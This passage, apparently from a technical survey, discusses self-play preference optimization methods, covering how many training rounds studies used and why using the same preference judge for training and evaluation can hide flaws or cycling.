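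**Longer runs.** Three rounds are still the norm in 2026. Nan and colleagues, *S-SPPO*, and Huang and colleagues all stop there. Liu and colleagues are the exception, with 42 rounds. A three-round run would have missed INPO's late decline. Larger steps can partly substitute for more rounds because each one moves the policy farther around a cycle, but the sweep shows that they can also wreck the model.

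In *S-SPPO*, PairRM supplies the training preferences and also picks the checkpoint for the next round, so a flaw in PairRM affects both. Nan and colleagues avoid this by training on one judge's preferences and testing with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4-Turbo. Liu and colleagues deliberately kept the training judge for testing, so that the test would measure the same game the model had trained on. A developer can use a new judge to check whether the answers really improved, but needs the training judge to check whether the policy is cycling, because a circle in one judge's preferences may not exist in another's.
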